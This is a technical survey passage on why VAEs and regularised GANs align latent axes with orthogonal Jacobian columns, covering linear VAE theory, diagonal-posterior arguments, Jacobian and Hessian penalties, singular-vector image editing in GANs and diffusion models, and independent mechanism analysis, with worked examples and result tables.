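Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions, the principal components, are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues are the variances along them. In 1999 Tipping and Bishop recast PCA as a latent-variable model, probabilistic PCA. It draws z from a standard Gaussian, applies a linear decoder W, and adds a mean μ and independent noise of variance σ² to every entry of x:

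x = Wz + μ + noise.

Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, restate the solution. The likelihood is highest when

W = U (Λ − σ²I)^½ R,

where the columns of U are the d leading principal components, Λ is a diagonal matrix of the variances along them, and R is any rotation. The data's covariance under the model is WWᵀ + σ²I, and R cancels in WWᵀ. Maximum likelihood therefore finds the subspace that the principal components span, but not the components themselves.

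The posterior does depend on R. Given x, the distribution of z is Gaussian, and its precision matrix (the inverse of its covariance) is

(WᵀW + σ²I)/σ².

This matrix is diagonal exactly when the columns of W are orthogonal.

A linear VAE combines the same decoder with an encoder whose mean is a linear function of x and whose covariance is diagonal. Its ELBO equals

log p(x) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)).

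The first term is the same for every R. The second term is zero only if the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior, which requires the true posterior to be diagonal. If the variances in Λ are all different, only signed permutations R, which reorder the axes and flip their signs, make it diagonal. At the maximum of the ELBO, the columns of W are then the principal components, each scaled separately.

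Lucas and colleagues also prove that training cannot get stuck at a rotated solution. Wherever the gradient of the ELBO is zero but the columns of W are not orthogonal, some small rotation of the latent space raises the ELBO, so the point is a saddle. On 1,000 MNIST images of handwritten digits, their linear VAEs reached almost exactly the maximum likelihood of probabilistic PCA, as the theory predicts.

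### What a 45-degree rotation costs

Suppose the noise variance is 1 and the decoder matrix W has singular values 3 and 1 along the latent axes. Then WᵀW = diag(9, 1), and the posterior precision is diag(10, 2). A diagonal posterior can match this exactly.

Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees. The precision matrix becomes

[[6, 4], [4, 6]],

and the two coordinates have a posterior correlation of −2/3. In other words, the same image could have come from a higher z₁ with a lower z₂, or the reverse. A diagonal posterior cannot represent this correlation. The closest one, as measured by the KL divergence in the ELBO, keeps the diagonal entries of the precision matrix and drops the rest. By a formula that Lucas and colleagues derive, it falls short by half the logarithm of the product of those entries divided by the determinant:

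½ ln(36/20) ≈ 0.29 nats

for every data point, where a nat is the unit of log-probability for natural logarithms. Both decoders give the data exactly the same likelihood, so the difference comes entirely from the restriction on the encoder.

At an angle θ, the loss is ½ ln(1 + 0.8 sin² 2θ). It is about 0.04 nats at 10 degrees, peaks at 45 degrees, and returns to zero at 90 degrees, where the axes have swapped places. Gradient descent on the ELBO therefore turns the latent space towards the nearest aligned position from almost any starting angle.

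If both singular values are 3, however, WᵀW equals 9I and the posterior precision equals 10I in every orientation. The columns of W stay orthogonal under any rotation, so the penalty is always zero and doesn't favor any orientation. If the values are 3 and 2.9, the preference is very weak, because a 45-degree rotation raises the penalty by less than 0.0005 nats.

Rolínek and colleagues tested this case by training linear β-VAEs on points from a unit square, mapped linearly into three dimensions. The true factors were the square's two coordinates. When both had the same scale, different runs produced arbitrarily rotated latents, and the average disentanglement score was 0.51 out of 1. The score rose to 0.76 when one factor had 1.2 times the scale of the other, and to 0.98 at a ratio of 1.5. In theory any difference in scale is enough for disentanglement, but at a ratio of 1.2 the results still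 varied widely between runs.

### Extending the argument to nonlinear decoders

A nonlinear decoder has a different Jacobian J at each point. Rolínek and colleagues use J to approximate the decoder as linear near each encoded image. They study the loss that VAE software minimises in practice, with squared error for reconstruction.

They assume that training has reached what they call the polarized regime, in which every latent coordinate is either active or passive. The posterior of an active coordinate is much narrower than the prior. A passive coordinate carries only noise, and the decoder ignores it. In this regime the KL penalty simplifies. In β-VAEs trained on five datasets, the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true one for at least 90% of training.

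The encoder adds independent noise of variance σ_j² to each coordinate, which increases the reconstruction error. To first order, the average increase is

‖c₁‖²σ₁² + … + ‖c_d‖²σ_d²,

where c_j is the j-th column of J. There are no cross terms because the noise in different coordinates is uncorrelated, which is where the diagonal posterior enters the argument.

Training could reduce this error by shrinking all the σ_j, but the KL penalty includes −log σ_j² for each coordinate, which discourages narrow posteriors. Holding the penalty fixed also fixes the product of the σ_j. The error is then smallest when coordinates with longer columns get less noise, so that every term in the sum is equal. This minimum is proportional to a power of the product of the column lengths.

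Rotating the latent space changes the lengths of the columns of J but not the volume of the box they span. By Hadamard's inequality, the product of the lengths is at least this volume, with equality only when the columns are perpendicular. The noise therefore adds the least error when the columns are perpendicular. In the example with singular values 3 and 1, the product of the column lengths is 3 in the aligned position, and the noise adds at least 6σ₁σ₂ to the error. After a 45-degree rotation, both columns have length √5, so the product is 5 and the minimum rises to 10σ₁σ₂.

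The main theorem of Rolínek and colleagues states that every local minimum of this noise problem is global, and that at each one the Jacobian at every data point has orthogonal columns. But the theorem assumes that the rotation and noise can be optimised separately at each data point, whereas the Jacobians of a smooth decoder at neighbouring points constrain each other. It also holds the noise-free reconstruction fixed, and it takes the logarithm of the noise error before summing over images, which the researchers admit makes their argument indirect. The theorem therefore identifies a pressure towards orthogonal columns but does not guarantee that a trained network will have them.

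### Diagonal and full posteriors compared

If the diagonal posterior causes the alignment, giving the encoder a full covariance matrix should remove it. Rolínek and colleagues compared the two versions. For each image, they computed the SVD of the decoder's Jacobian and measured the distance from V, the matrix of right singular vectors, to the nearest signed permutation matrix. This distance is zero when the alignment is perfect. They measured disentanglement with a variant of MIG that also handles continuous factors.

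| Data | Distance, diagonal posterior | Distance, full posterior | Score, diagonal posterior | Score, full posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 | 1.73 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Square mapped linearly into 3 dimensions | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Square mapped by a random network into 6 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| MNIST digits | 1.59 | 1.93 | n/a | n/a |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 1.36 | 2.02 | n/a | n/a |

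The diagonal posterior gave better alignment than the full posterior on all five datasets and better disentanglement on all three with known factors. On dSprites, the full-posterior models were about as poorly aligned as plain autoencoders (1.62), which have no posterior. Among repeated β-VAE runs on dSprites, those with better alignment tended to have higher disentanglement scores.

The 12,000 models of Locatello and colleagues could not provide this comparison, because they all had diagonal posteriors. Researchers have since also tried replacing the diagonal posterior with a normalizing flow. On images, though, alignment under the diagonal posterior was far from complete. On MNIST, it reduced the distance only to 1.59, from 2.11 for a random decoder. The strength of the KL penalty, β, also matters. If β is too small, the pressure towards orthogonality is negligible, and if it is too large,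 the model stops using coordinates that it needs to represent all the factors.

### The posterior covariance and JᵀJ

Kumar and Poole (2020), in *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, derived a more explicit link between the encoder and the decoder's Jacobian. They expand log p(x|z) to second order around the encoder's mean and ask which posterior covariance Σ maximises the objective. With Gaussian pixel noise of variance 1, the answer is

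Σ = (I + JᵀJ/β)⁻¹, or equivalently JᵀJ = β(Σ⁻¹ − I).

For β = 1 and the linear decoder with singular values 3 and 1, this again gives the precision diag(10, 2). For nonlinear decoders, the formula is only approximate and requires either a narrow posterior, which a small β produces, or small higher derivatives. It also neglects the decoder's second derivatives. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) contains a more general version, and Allen later derived an exact identity.

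The formula gives the best covariance when Σ is unrestricted. A diagonal posterior can reach this optimum only where JᵀJ is diagonal, so restricting the encoder to diagonal posteriors pushes the decoder toward a diagonal JᵀJ. The same reasoning applies to other restrictions. Kumar and Poole trained VAEs on MNIST whose encoders allowed correlations only within small groups of two or three coordinates, and in many cases JᵀJ developed the same block structure.

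Substituting the best Σ into the objective removes the random sampling and leaves an ordinary autoencoder with explicit penalties. If h(x) is the encoder's mean, training minimises

½‖x − g(h(x))‖² + (β/2)‖h(x)‖² + (β/2) ln det(I + JᵀJ/β).

The full Jacobian is expensive to compute, so Kumar and Poole replace the last term with an upper bound that needs only the column lengths:

(β/2) Σ_i ln(1 + ‖c_i‖²/β).

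This replacement also makes the objective depend on orientation. The determinant depends only on the singular values, so it is the same in every orientation and cannot favour any axes. The upper bound changes with orientation and equals the determinant term only when the columns are orthogonal. In the example, with β = 1, the determinant term is ½ ln 20 in both positions, but the bound rises from ½ ln 20 in the aligned position to ½ ln 36 after the 45-degree rotation. The increase matches the earlier gap of 0.29 nats, which is exactly the penalty from restricting Σ to be diagonal before optimising it.

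In principle, then, one could give an autoencoder the same preference for orthogonal columns without adding random noise. Kumar and Poole trained such a model on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, sampling one column of the Jacobian at a time. The faces it generated were similar in quality to those of a β-VAE over a wide range of β. This comparison did not measure disentanglement.

Kumar and Poole also explain how this fits with the impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues. The theorem's map f mixes the latents without changing the data distribution, but it changes the posterior. Suppose the original model has a diagonal Gaussian posterior whose variances are all different. Any rotation other than a signed permutation makes the posterior non-diagonal, so the ELBO falls even though the likelihood stays the same. The theorem's construction therefore does not apply to a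 β-VAE with a Gaussian prior unless two or more posterior variances are equal.

They checked this on two-dimensional data from simple linear and nonlinear decoders, with 420 training runs in each experiment. As the ELBO rose, runs with a diagonal posterior converged on one solution, up to the order and sign of the axes. Gradient descent can itself bias solutions toward certain axes, so they built random rotations into the encoder's parameters to rule this out as the cause.

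If the optimum is unique, the large differences that Locatello and colleagues found between random seeds need explaining. Kumar and Poole leave the question open but offer three possible reasons: some runs may have stopped short of the optimum, the scores may be sensitive to harmless rescaling of coordinates, and the datasets are finite. Nearly equal singular values could also contribute, because the ELBO then barely changes under rotation.

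### Principal directions need not be the true factors

If the linear decoder A from the earlier example, with columns (3, 4) and (0, 5), generated the data with noise variance 1, the posterior precision under A is [[26, 20], [20, 26]]. The best diagonal posterior then loses ½ ln(676/276) ≈ 0.45 nats per data point under A and nothing under B. The ELBO is therefore higher for B, the spurious solution, than for A, the true one, and collecting more data does not help.

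The β-VAEs failed in a different way on the unit square with equal scales. They did not recover its two coordinates, although linear ICA would. Rolínek and colleagues point out that a β-VAE responds to sources of variance rather than to statistical independence.

Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, developed this objection to their own 2019 argument. They acknowledged that the argument showed only that the decoder's columns tend to be perpendicular, not which perpendicular directions in data space they follow. For linear models, they proved under a simplified version of the loss that these directions are the principal components. For nonlinear decoders, they offered the intuition that the alignment depends on the principal directions of the data within a small region, because the encoder's noise is small and reaches only nearby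 points.

They hypothesized that VAEs do well on the standard benchmarks because the true factors there happen to coincide with these local directions. If so, a small change to the images could make the models align with different directions without altering the factors.

They tested this on dSprites and Shapes3D, which contains rendered scenes of a single object in a room. They trained β-VAEs many times on the original images and selected the models with the highest and lowest MIG. The encoders of these models gave two coordinate systems for the same data, one disentangled and one entangled. The researchers then trained a network to compute a faint pattern from each image's true factors and add it to the image. They chose the patterns so that a decoder could reconstruct the altered images more accurately from the entangled coordinates and less accurately from the disentangled ones. No pixel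 changed by more than 0.1 in dSprites or 0.175 in Shapes3D, on a scale from 0 to 1. Finally, they trained new models on the altered images and, as a control, others on images with random noise of the same maximum size.

On Shapes3D, the average MIG over ten random seeds was as follows.

| Method | Original images | Altered images | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
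| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

The β-VAE's score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder, which scored 0.06 on the original images. SlowVAE and PCL (permutation contrastive learning) both learn from the order of images in a sequence. SlowVAE is a VAE with an identifiability proof, but its score also collapsed, which suggests that its success had depended more on the local structure of the data than on the conditions in the proof. The alteration did not affect PCL, which is not a VAE, so the factors could still be recovered from the altered images, at least by a method that can use their order.

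The evidence from dSprites is weaker. The β-VAE's score fell from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise alone reduced it to 0.14, perhaps because the noise hid faint factors such as rotation. The choice of score also matters. On the disentanglement part of DCI, the β-VAE's score on Shapes3D fell from 0.73 to 0.43, and noise alone reduced it to 0.56. Retuning the penalty strength did not restore the scores, except at settings so strong that the models dropped some of the factors.

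Zietlow and colleagues also show several entangled β-VAEs trained on the original Shapes3D images, which mixed wall colour and viewing angle in much the same way. Colour became the angle around the centre of a two-dimensional latent plane, and viewing angle became the distance from the centre. This resembles the choice between (x, y) and (r, θ) for the ball on the field, since the two coordinates in either system move the ball in perpendicular directions. Local orthogonality therefore may not distinguish the disentangled solution from the entangled one, and small differences in variance can determine which one the model learns.

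Zietlow and colleagues designed the patterns to defeat VAEs, so the experiment does not show how often the true factors and the local principal directions disagree in ordinary data. They left open whether real images have the convenient structure of the benchmarks.

### Colour in the latent spaces of text-to-image models

Researchers can study this question on photographs by looking at colour, because its principal directions are well known. Across natural scenes, the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor are strongly correlated. Removing the correlations gives one axis for brightness and two for opposing colours, red against green and blue against yellow. If VAEs follow the principal directions of their data, these axes should appear in their latent spaces.

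In October 2026, Santamaria, Wang and colleagues looked for them in the VAEs of five text-to-image systems, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.2 (*On Color Alignment in VAE Latent Spaces and Its Applications*). These systems generate images in a VAE's latent space and then decode them. The latent vector is a grid with 4 to 32 numbers, called channels, at each position.

The researchers used a million small image patches to fit a linear approximation to each encoder, then computed the SVD of that approximation. In all five models, the leading singular vectors on the image side included colourless patterns and two pairs of opposing colours. These are the patterns the encoders respond to most strongly, but the SVD doesn't show whether they lie along the latent axes, because rotating the latent space would change only the singular vectors on the latent side and leave these patterns the same.

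Santamaria and colleagues also tested the axes directly by adding a constant to one channel at every position and decoding the result. Small constants changed the colours of the image and little else, while larger ones also disturbed edges and textures. Changing a single channel usually produced a mixture of colour changes, and several channels could have similar effects. They had to apply PCA to the measured effects of all the channels to separate brightness from the two colour directions. The models therefore share a colour subspace, but their individual axes do not generally match the colour axes.

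The exception was a set of smaller, three-channel models that the researchers trained themselves. In these models, one channel controlled brightness and the other two controlled the opposing colours, as expected for a VAE from the argument of Rolínek and colleagues. But plain autoencoders with three channels showed the same alignment, although their loss does not favour any rotation. Santamaria and colleagues note that the diagonal posterior cannot explain this case. Something else, perhaps in the architecture or the training procedure, must also be able to align the axes.

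The VAEs in text-to-image systems are also a weak test of the theory, because their developers set β to around 10⁻⁶ to keep reconstructions sharp. With singular values 3 and 1, a 45-degree rotation then adds only about 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the loss. Such a small penalty can still determine the orientation if nothing opposes it, and Rolínek and colleagues obtained near-perfect alignment on their linear data with β = 10⁻⁴. But text-to-image VAEs also train with perceptual and adversarial losses, which may favour other orientations.

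## Penalties on generator derivatives and singular-vector editing, from 2018

A GAN has no encoder, and so no diagonal posterior that could favour orthogonal Jacobian columns. One alternative is to add a penalty on the generator's derivatives to the training loss. The other is to compute the singular vectors of a trained generator's Jacobian and use them as directions for editing images, without retraining the generator. Ramesh, Choi and LeCun (2018) tried both in *A Spectral Regularizer for Unsupervised Disentanglement*. They also compared a GAN with a β-VAE, both trained on CelebA faces. Several of the β-VAE's right singular vectors lay close to latent axes, whereas the GAN's showed little structure, as one would expect if the diagonal posterior causes the alignment.

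### Pushing singular vectors onto the axes

The right singular vectors of J are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Power iteration finds the leading one by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by JᵀJ and rescaling it to length 1. Automatic differentiation computes these products without storing J. Finding the next eigenvector normally requires computing the leading one first, then removing its direction after every step. Ramesh and colleagues instead assume that the leading vector already lies along the first latent axis. Removing its direction then means setting the first entry to zero, so they can estimate all k vectors in parallel.

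If v̂_j is the estimate of the j-th vector and v̂_jj is its j-th entry, their penalty works out as

R = Σ_j w_j (1 − 2 v̂_jj²), with w_j = 2(k − j + 1)/(k(k + 1)).

It reaches its minimum of −1 when every vector lies along its own axis. The weights w_j favour the leading vectors because the shortcut is valid only if these vectors align before the others. With equal weights, the method failed to align them.

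This penalty requires axis alignment and also requires coordinate 1 to have the largest singular value everywhere. The Jacobian of the polar decoder for the ball on the field has singular values 1 and r, so its leading direction is the r axis inside the circle r = 1 and the θ axis outside it. Although the Jacobian's columns are orthogonal at every point, the penalty with k = 1 is −1 on one side of the circle and +1 on the other.

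On dSprites, Ramesh and colleagues used a score from the β-VAE paper. Each test uses pairs of images that match on the same factor, and a linear classifier must identify that factor from the average absolute difference between the latent vectors in each pair. The penalised GAN scored 92.3%, against 99.2% for a β-VAE, 61.6% for an ordinary VAE and 73.5% for InfoGAN, an earlier GAN designed for disentanglement. The penalised GAN was at some disadvantage because the researchers had to recover its latent vectors with an encoder trained afterwards, which was not always accurate.

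PCA scored 84.9% on the same test, which suggests the test is lenient. Suppose one factor varies twice as much as another and a model mixes the two by a 45-degree rotation. Holding the more variable factor fixed gives small differences in both coordinates, while holding the other fixed gives large differences in both. The classifier can tell these cases apart almost every time, even though neither coordinate matches a factor.

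On CelebA, some neighbouring coordinates changed the same attribute. In a model with k = 16, coordinates 1 to 3 all changed how dark the hair was, and coordinates 4 to 6 all changed the smile. The β-VAE's singular vectors had aligned with certain axes, but Ramesh and colleagues found that moving along these axes did not reliably change just one attribute.

### Penalising mixed second derivatives

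*The Hessian Penalty* (Peebles et al., 2020) is based on the idea that the effect of changing one coordinate should not depend on the values of the others. For a single pixel x_p, the effect of coordinate i is ∂x_p/∂z_i, which does not depend on z_j if the mixed derivative ∂²x_p/∂z_i∂z_j is zero. These mixed derivatives are the off-diagonal entries of the pixel's Hessian H, the d × d matrix of its second derivatives. The penalty is computed by summing their squares for each pixel and taking the largest sum.

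A trick due to Hutchinson makes this cheap to estimate. Let v be a random vector whose entries are each +1 or −1. Then

vᵀHv = Σ_i H_ii + Σ_{i≠j} H_ij v_i v_j.

The diagonal part is the same for every v, so only the off-diagonal entries contribute to the variance, which equals 2 Σ_{i≠j} H_ij². Three generated images are enough to approximate vᵀHv:

vᵀHv ≈ [g(z + εv) − 2g(z) + g(z − εv)]/ε².

Peebles and colleagues typically use two random vectors, so each estimate needs five images. They set the step size ε to 0.1. With a step this large, the estimate is also sensitive to bends in piecewise linear networks, whose exact second derivatives are zero almost everywhere.

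Peebles et al. applied the Hessian Penalty to ProGAN, a GAN for high-resolution images, with 12 latent coordinates. In practice they penalised the outputs of the first ten convolutional layers, not the pixels. One dataset mixed photographs of shoes with line drawings of shoes. Others came from CLEVR, a set of rendered scenes. CLEVR-Simple has one object with four factors, and CLEVR-Complex has two objects with ten factors in total.

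The penalty made the pixels' Hessians more diagonal. On CLEVR-Complex, the largest entry lay on the diagonal in 85.4% of cases after fine-tuning with the penalty, compared with 63.8% after the same amount of ordinary training. Yet a single coordinate still controlled the colours of both objects, which vary independently in the data. On CLEVR-Simple, six of the 12 coordinates stopped having any visible effect. The penalty favours this outcome because the mixed derivatives of a coordinate with no effect are zero.

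The main score was perceptual path length (PPL), which measures how much an image changes when its latent vector moves a short way towards another random one. Fine-tuning improved PPL from 1810 to 554 on the shoes and from 61.5 to 39.7 on CLEVR-Simple. Image quality got worse on the shoes, where the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, rose from 14.0 to 17.3. However, PPL measures smoothness, and with a Gaussian prior, rotating the latent space does not change it. It therefore cannot detect the mixing that makes a solution spurious in the linear case.

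### Penalising dot products between columns

In 2021, Wei, Shi and colleagues, in *Orthogonal Jacobian Regularization for Unsupervised Disentanglement in Image Generation*, penalised the off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ directly. Their method, OroJaR, adds up

Σ_{i≠j} (c_i · c_j)²

over several layers of the generator, where c_i is column i of that layer's Jacobian. The same trick works with JᵀJ in place of H. Since vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖², one only needs the variance of ‖Jv‖² over random sign vectors, and

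Jv ≈ [g(z + εv) − g(z)]/ε.

The linear decoder A from the earlier example has columns (3, 4) and (0, 5). For v = (1, 1), Av is (3, 9), with squared length 90. For v = (1, −1), Av is (3, −1), with squared length 10. The variance of the squared length is 40² = 1600, which equals 2(20² + 20²) because the columns' dot product is 20. For the rotated decoder B, whose columns are orthogonal, both squared lengths are 50 and the variance is zero.

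A and B also show that OroJaR and the Hessian Penalty impose different conditions. Both decoders are linear, so all their second derivatives are zero and the Hessian Penalty cannot distinguish them. The polar decoder does the opposite. Its columns are orthogonal everywhere, but its mixed derivative is

∂²g/∂r∂θ = (−sin θ, cos θ),

which has length 1 at every point. The effect of changing the angle therefore depends on the radius.

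A diagonal Hessian for every pixel means that the image is a sum of separate contributions, g(z) = g₁(z₁) + … + g_d(z_d). Horizontal and vertical position do not combine this way. For a round sprite with soft edges, the two Jacobian columns are orthogonal by symmetry, but how much a pixel brightens when the sprite moves right depends on the sprite's vertical position. When the true decoder is a sum, its curvature can make the Hessian Penalty informative. With two coordinates, rotating the latent space by an angle φ creates a mixed derivative of size |sin φ cos φ| · ‖g₁″ − g₂″‖, so the penalty detects the rotation unless the two second derivatives are equal.

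Wei and colleagues argue that OroJaR indirectly makes the Hessian diagonal as well. They expand the squared mixed derivative into dot products between Jacobian columns at neighbouring points, and expect these to be small if the columns are orthogonal. But the expansion divides by the squares of small steps, so small dot products need not give a small result, and the polar decoder is a counterexample.

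The main comparison used the variation predictability score (VP), which measures how well a classifier can tell which latent coordinate changed between two images. It included SeFa, which needs no training and takes the SVD of the generator's first weight matrix. The scores, in per cent, were as follows.

| Data | Unpenalised GAN | SeFa | Hessian Penalty | OroJaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and shoes | 15.5 | 24.1 | 28.6 | 32.3 |
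| CLEVR-Simple | 27.2 | 58.4 | 71.3 | 76.9 |
| CLEVR-Complex | 25.5 | 30.9 | 42.9 | 48.8 |
| dSprites | 30.9 | 48.6 | 48.5 | 54.7 |

OroJaR performed best on every dataset. On dSprites, the sample images show five coordinates that control horizontal position, vertical position, rotation, size and shape, and a sixth that has no effect. Part of the gain may come from the architecture, since Wei and colleagues found that removing the normalisation and activation after the first layer improved their results.

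VP does not use the true factors. If one coordinate moves a ball along one diagonal of the field and another moves it along the other diagonal, a classifier can distinguish them as easily as horizontal and vertical movements. The table therefore shows that OroJaR makes the coordinates' effects more distinct, but it doesn't show that the coordinates match the true factors. None of the three penalties came with a proof of identifiability. A theorem that supports penalising non-orthogonal Jacobian columns came later, and other researchers have penalised non-sparse Jacobians.

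### Editing images with a trained GAN

Singular vectors can be used for editing even when they do not lie along the axes. One can compute v_i at a given latent vector, take a small step along it and repeat. Ramesh and colleagues did this with an unpenalised GAN trained on dSprites with three latent coordinates. Following the leading singular vector first shrank a square, then turned it into a heart, enlarged it and began to rotate it. On CelebA, the leading singular vector changed the angle of the face, gender, hair length or hair colour, depending on the starting point. Each edit looked fairly clean, but the leading singular vector did not correspond to any one factor.

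Choi, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Not Escape From the Manifold*, developed a faster version for StyleGAN2. This GAN has a mapping network that turns Gaussian noise z into an intermediate vector w, from which a second network generates the image. Choi and colleagues take the SVD of the mapping network's Jacobian and use the left singular vectors as directions in w-space. Computing them takes about 0.05 seconds. They prove that PCA on a small cloud of w vectors around the chosen point finds the same directions when the mapping network is approximated as linear there. Moving 12 units through w-space along directions from SeFa or from GANSpace, which applies PCA to w-space as a whole, badly damaged the faces. Moving the same distance along the local directions did much less damage.

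Singular vectors are also less meaningful as directions when their singular values are nearly equal, because a slight change in the generator can then rotate them substantially. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) reports that in StyleGAN and StyleGAN2, different directions influence the image more evenly in w-space than in z-space.

Clean edits of this kind are not evidence that the latent axes match the factors. Rotating the latent space by R changes the Jacobian from J = USVᵀ to JR = US(RᵀV)ᵀ. The editing directions rotate with the latent space, so the edited images do not change.

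Models that fit the data equally well can also give different edits. In the lamp example, the true decoder has two equal singular values everywhere, so they don't single out any editing direction. The spurious decoder, with the coordinates "total" and "share", has two distinct singular values at almost every point, so it has two definite editing directions.

### Editing images with a diffusion model

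A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. It has no short latent vector, because the noisy image at each step is as large as the final one. But at every noise level t, the network can predict the clean image from the noisy one, and this prediction has a Jacobian. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* took a related approach in 2023, deriving editing directions from a pullback metric, which measures how much changes to the noisy image affect the network's internal features.

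Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing*, computed the SVD of the Jacobian of the predicted clean image with respect to the noisy image. In several models, the Jacobian's numerical rank was less than a tenth of the number of image dimensions at noise levels between 0.2 and 0.7, where 0 is clean and 1 is pure noise. Because the prediction was also close to linear over large steps, adding λv_i to the noisy image changes the predicted clean image by about λs_i u_i, where v_i, s_i and u_i are the i-th right singular vector, singular value and left singular vector. A single change at one noise level is therefore enough for an edit.

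To edit only the eyes, for example, the user supplies a mask. The method takes a leading singular vector v of the Jacobian for the pixels inside the mask, and then removes the part of v that would affect the pixels outside it:

v_p = (I − V̄V̄ᵀ)v,

where the columns of V̄ are the leading right singular vectors for the outside pixels. Human raters judged 80% of these edits successful, compared with 55% for the best of five alternatives. When the researchers reused a direction on other images, the success rate was 91%. This is better evidence for directions that work beyond a single point than any one edited image could be. But the mask, which comes from a person or a segmentation program, determines which part of the image changes, so the separation between eyes and hair is not something the SVD discovered.

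Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem for images that lie on a few perpendicular low-dimensional subspaces, with an isotropic Gaussian distribution on each. As the noise level approaches 1, the leading singular vectors of the Jacobian span these subspaces, but the theorem does not identify particular directions within them. With only one subspace, the Jacobian is a constant times the projection onto it, so all its non-zero singular values are equal and any set of perpendicular directions in the subspace is an equally valid choice of singular vectors, which is the same rotation problem that Gaussian factors have.

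Later methods get their directions from different sources. *ELROND* (2026) looks for them in the text prompt's embedding. It multiplies differences between images by the transposed Jacobian, which removes changes the prompt cannot produce. *GeoEdit* (2026) estimates mutually perpendicular directions along the surface of realistic images, and shows edits that smoothly change pose, expression or lighting. People still have to look at the results to decide what a direction means, a limitation that *SCALEX* (2025) notes for both Jacobian and PCA methods.

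### From local directions to global coordinates

Choosing an editing direction at every point of the latent space defines a vector field. Several such fields can be the axes of a coordinate system only if the order of edits doesn't matter, so that raising z₁ by one and then z₂ by one leads to the same point as doing the reverse. Aoshima and Matsubara (2022), in *Deep Curvilinear Editing*, use the standard theorem that if the order doesn't matter and the fields are linearly independent, they are the axes of a coordinate system near any point.

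Suppose the ball is one metre from the centre of the field, and the two edits move it one metre outwards and one metre anticlockwise around the centre. Moving it outwards first leaves it two metres from the centre at an angle of 29 degrees. Moving it around first leaves it at the same distance but at 57 degrees. If the second edit is measured as an angle instead of a distance, the order no longer matters, and the edits give the coordinates r and θ. In two dimensions, some rescaling of this kind always works near a given point.

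With three or more latent dimensions, there may be no coordinate system that follows the singular vectors, even though they are perpendicular at every point. For example, suppose two of them, v₁ and v₂, lie in the (z₁, z₂) plane and turn steadily as z₃ increases, like the steps of a spiral staircase. Moving along v₁ and then raising z₃ leads to a different point than raising z₃ first, because v₁ turns towards v₂ as z₃ increases. The two end points differ along v₂, which neither edit was supposed to change, and no choice of step lengths can fix this.

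Choi and colleagues measured how much the local directions vary in StyleGAN2 by comparing the subspaces spanned by the leading directions at different points. Subspaces at two random points were much further apart than those at two neighbouring points, though closer than random subspaces would be. A fixed set of directions can therefore capture only part of the structure. *Finding the global semantic representation in GAN through Frechet Mean* (2022) describes how to average the local directions into one global set, but this set cannot capture how the directions change from point to point.

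Aoshima and Matsubara tested how the order of edits affects StyleGAN2 faces. With WarpedGANSpace, a method that learns a field of directions for each attribute, changing the order altered the attribute scores by between 1.3% and 11.4%. With fixed directions, the error was at most 0.15%. WarpedGANSpace's fields are not singular vectors, so these results show that order can matter, but not how much it matters for Jacobian methods.

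Their own method trains a normalizing flow f from the latent space to a second space, shifts one coordinate there and maps the result back. The order of edits therefore cannot matter, and the measured errors were below 0.7%. Attributes still interfered with each other. An edit that changed a face's age score changed its fringe score 1.37 times as much. Edits also commute for every invertible f, including one followed by a swirl that mixes all the coordinates. Edits that are consistent across the whole latent space show that a coordinate system exists, but there are infinitely many such systems.

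## Independent mechanism analysis: orthogonality as a principle, 2021 to 2023

The diagonal posterior pushes VAEs towards orthogonal Jacobian columns, and researchers have added penalties that do the same to GANs. Neither fact is a reason to think that the true decoder, the process that generated the data, has orthogonal Jacobian columns. In 2021 Gresele and colleagues argued that it should, based on an idea from causal inference that the separate parts of a natural process are unrelated to one another. They call this approach independent mechanism analysis (IMA).

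### From causes to perpendicular columns

According to the principle of independent causal mechanisms, the process that generates a set of variables consists of modules that "do not inform or influence each other". This independence is not statistical. For example, altitude affects temperature, and the physical law that connects them stays the same if people build more towns in the mountains, even though this changes the distribution of the towns' altitudes.

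The general definition of this independence relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, which no algorithm can compute. Researchers therefore use substitutes such as information-geometric causal inference, which checks whether the density of a cause is uncorrelated with the log-determinant of the Jacobian of the map from cause to effect. This is useful when both cause and effect are observable, but Gresele and colleagues show that it cannot identify hidden factors. The Darmois construction produces spurious solutions whose coordinates are always uniform. These solutions always pass the check because a uniform density is constant and therefore uncorrelated with everything.

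They instead apply the principle inside the decoder, to the effects of the different factors. In a recording of several speakers, the Jacobian column for one speaker depends on where that person stands relative to the microphones and walls. Usually nobody has chosen one speaker's position to suit another's, so the columns should point in unrelated directions.

Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) treats "unrelated" directions as perpendicular because random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular. If we draw two directions uniformly at random in n dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. IMA idealises this by requiring the columns of the decoder Jacobian to be exactly perpendicular at every point.

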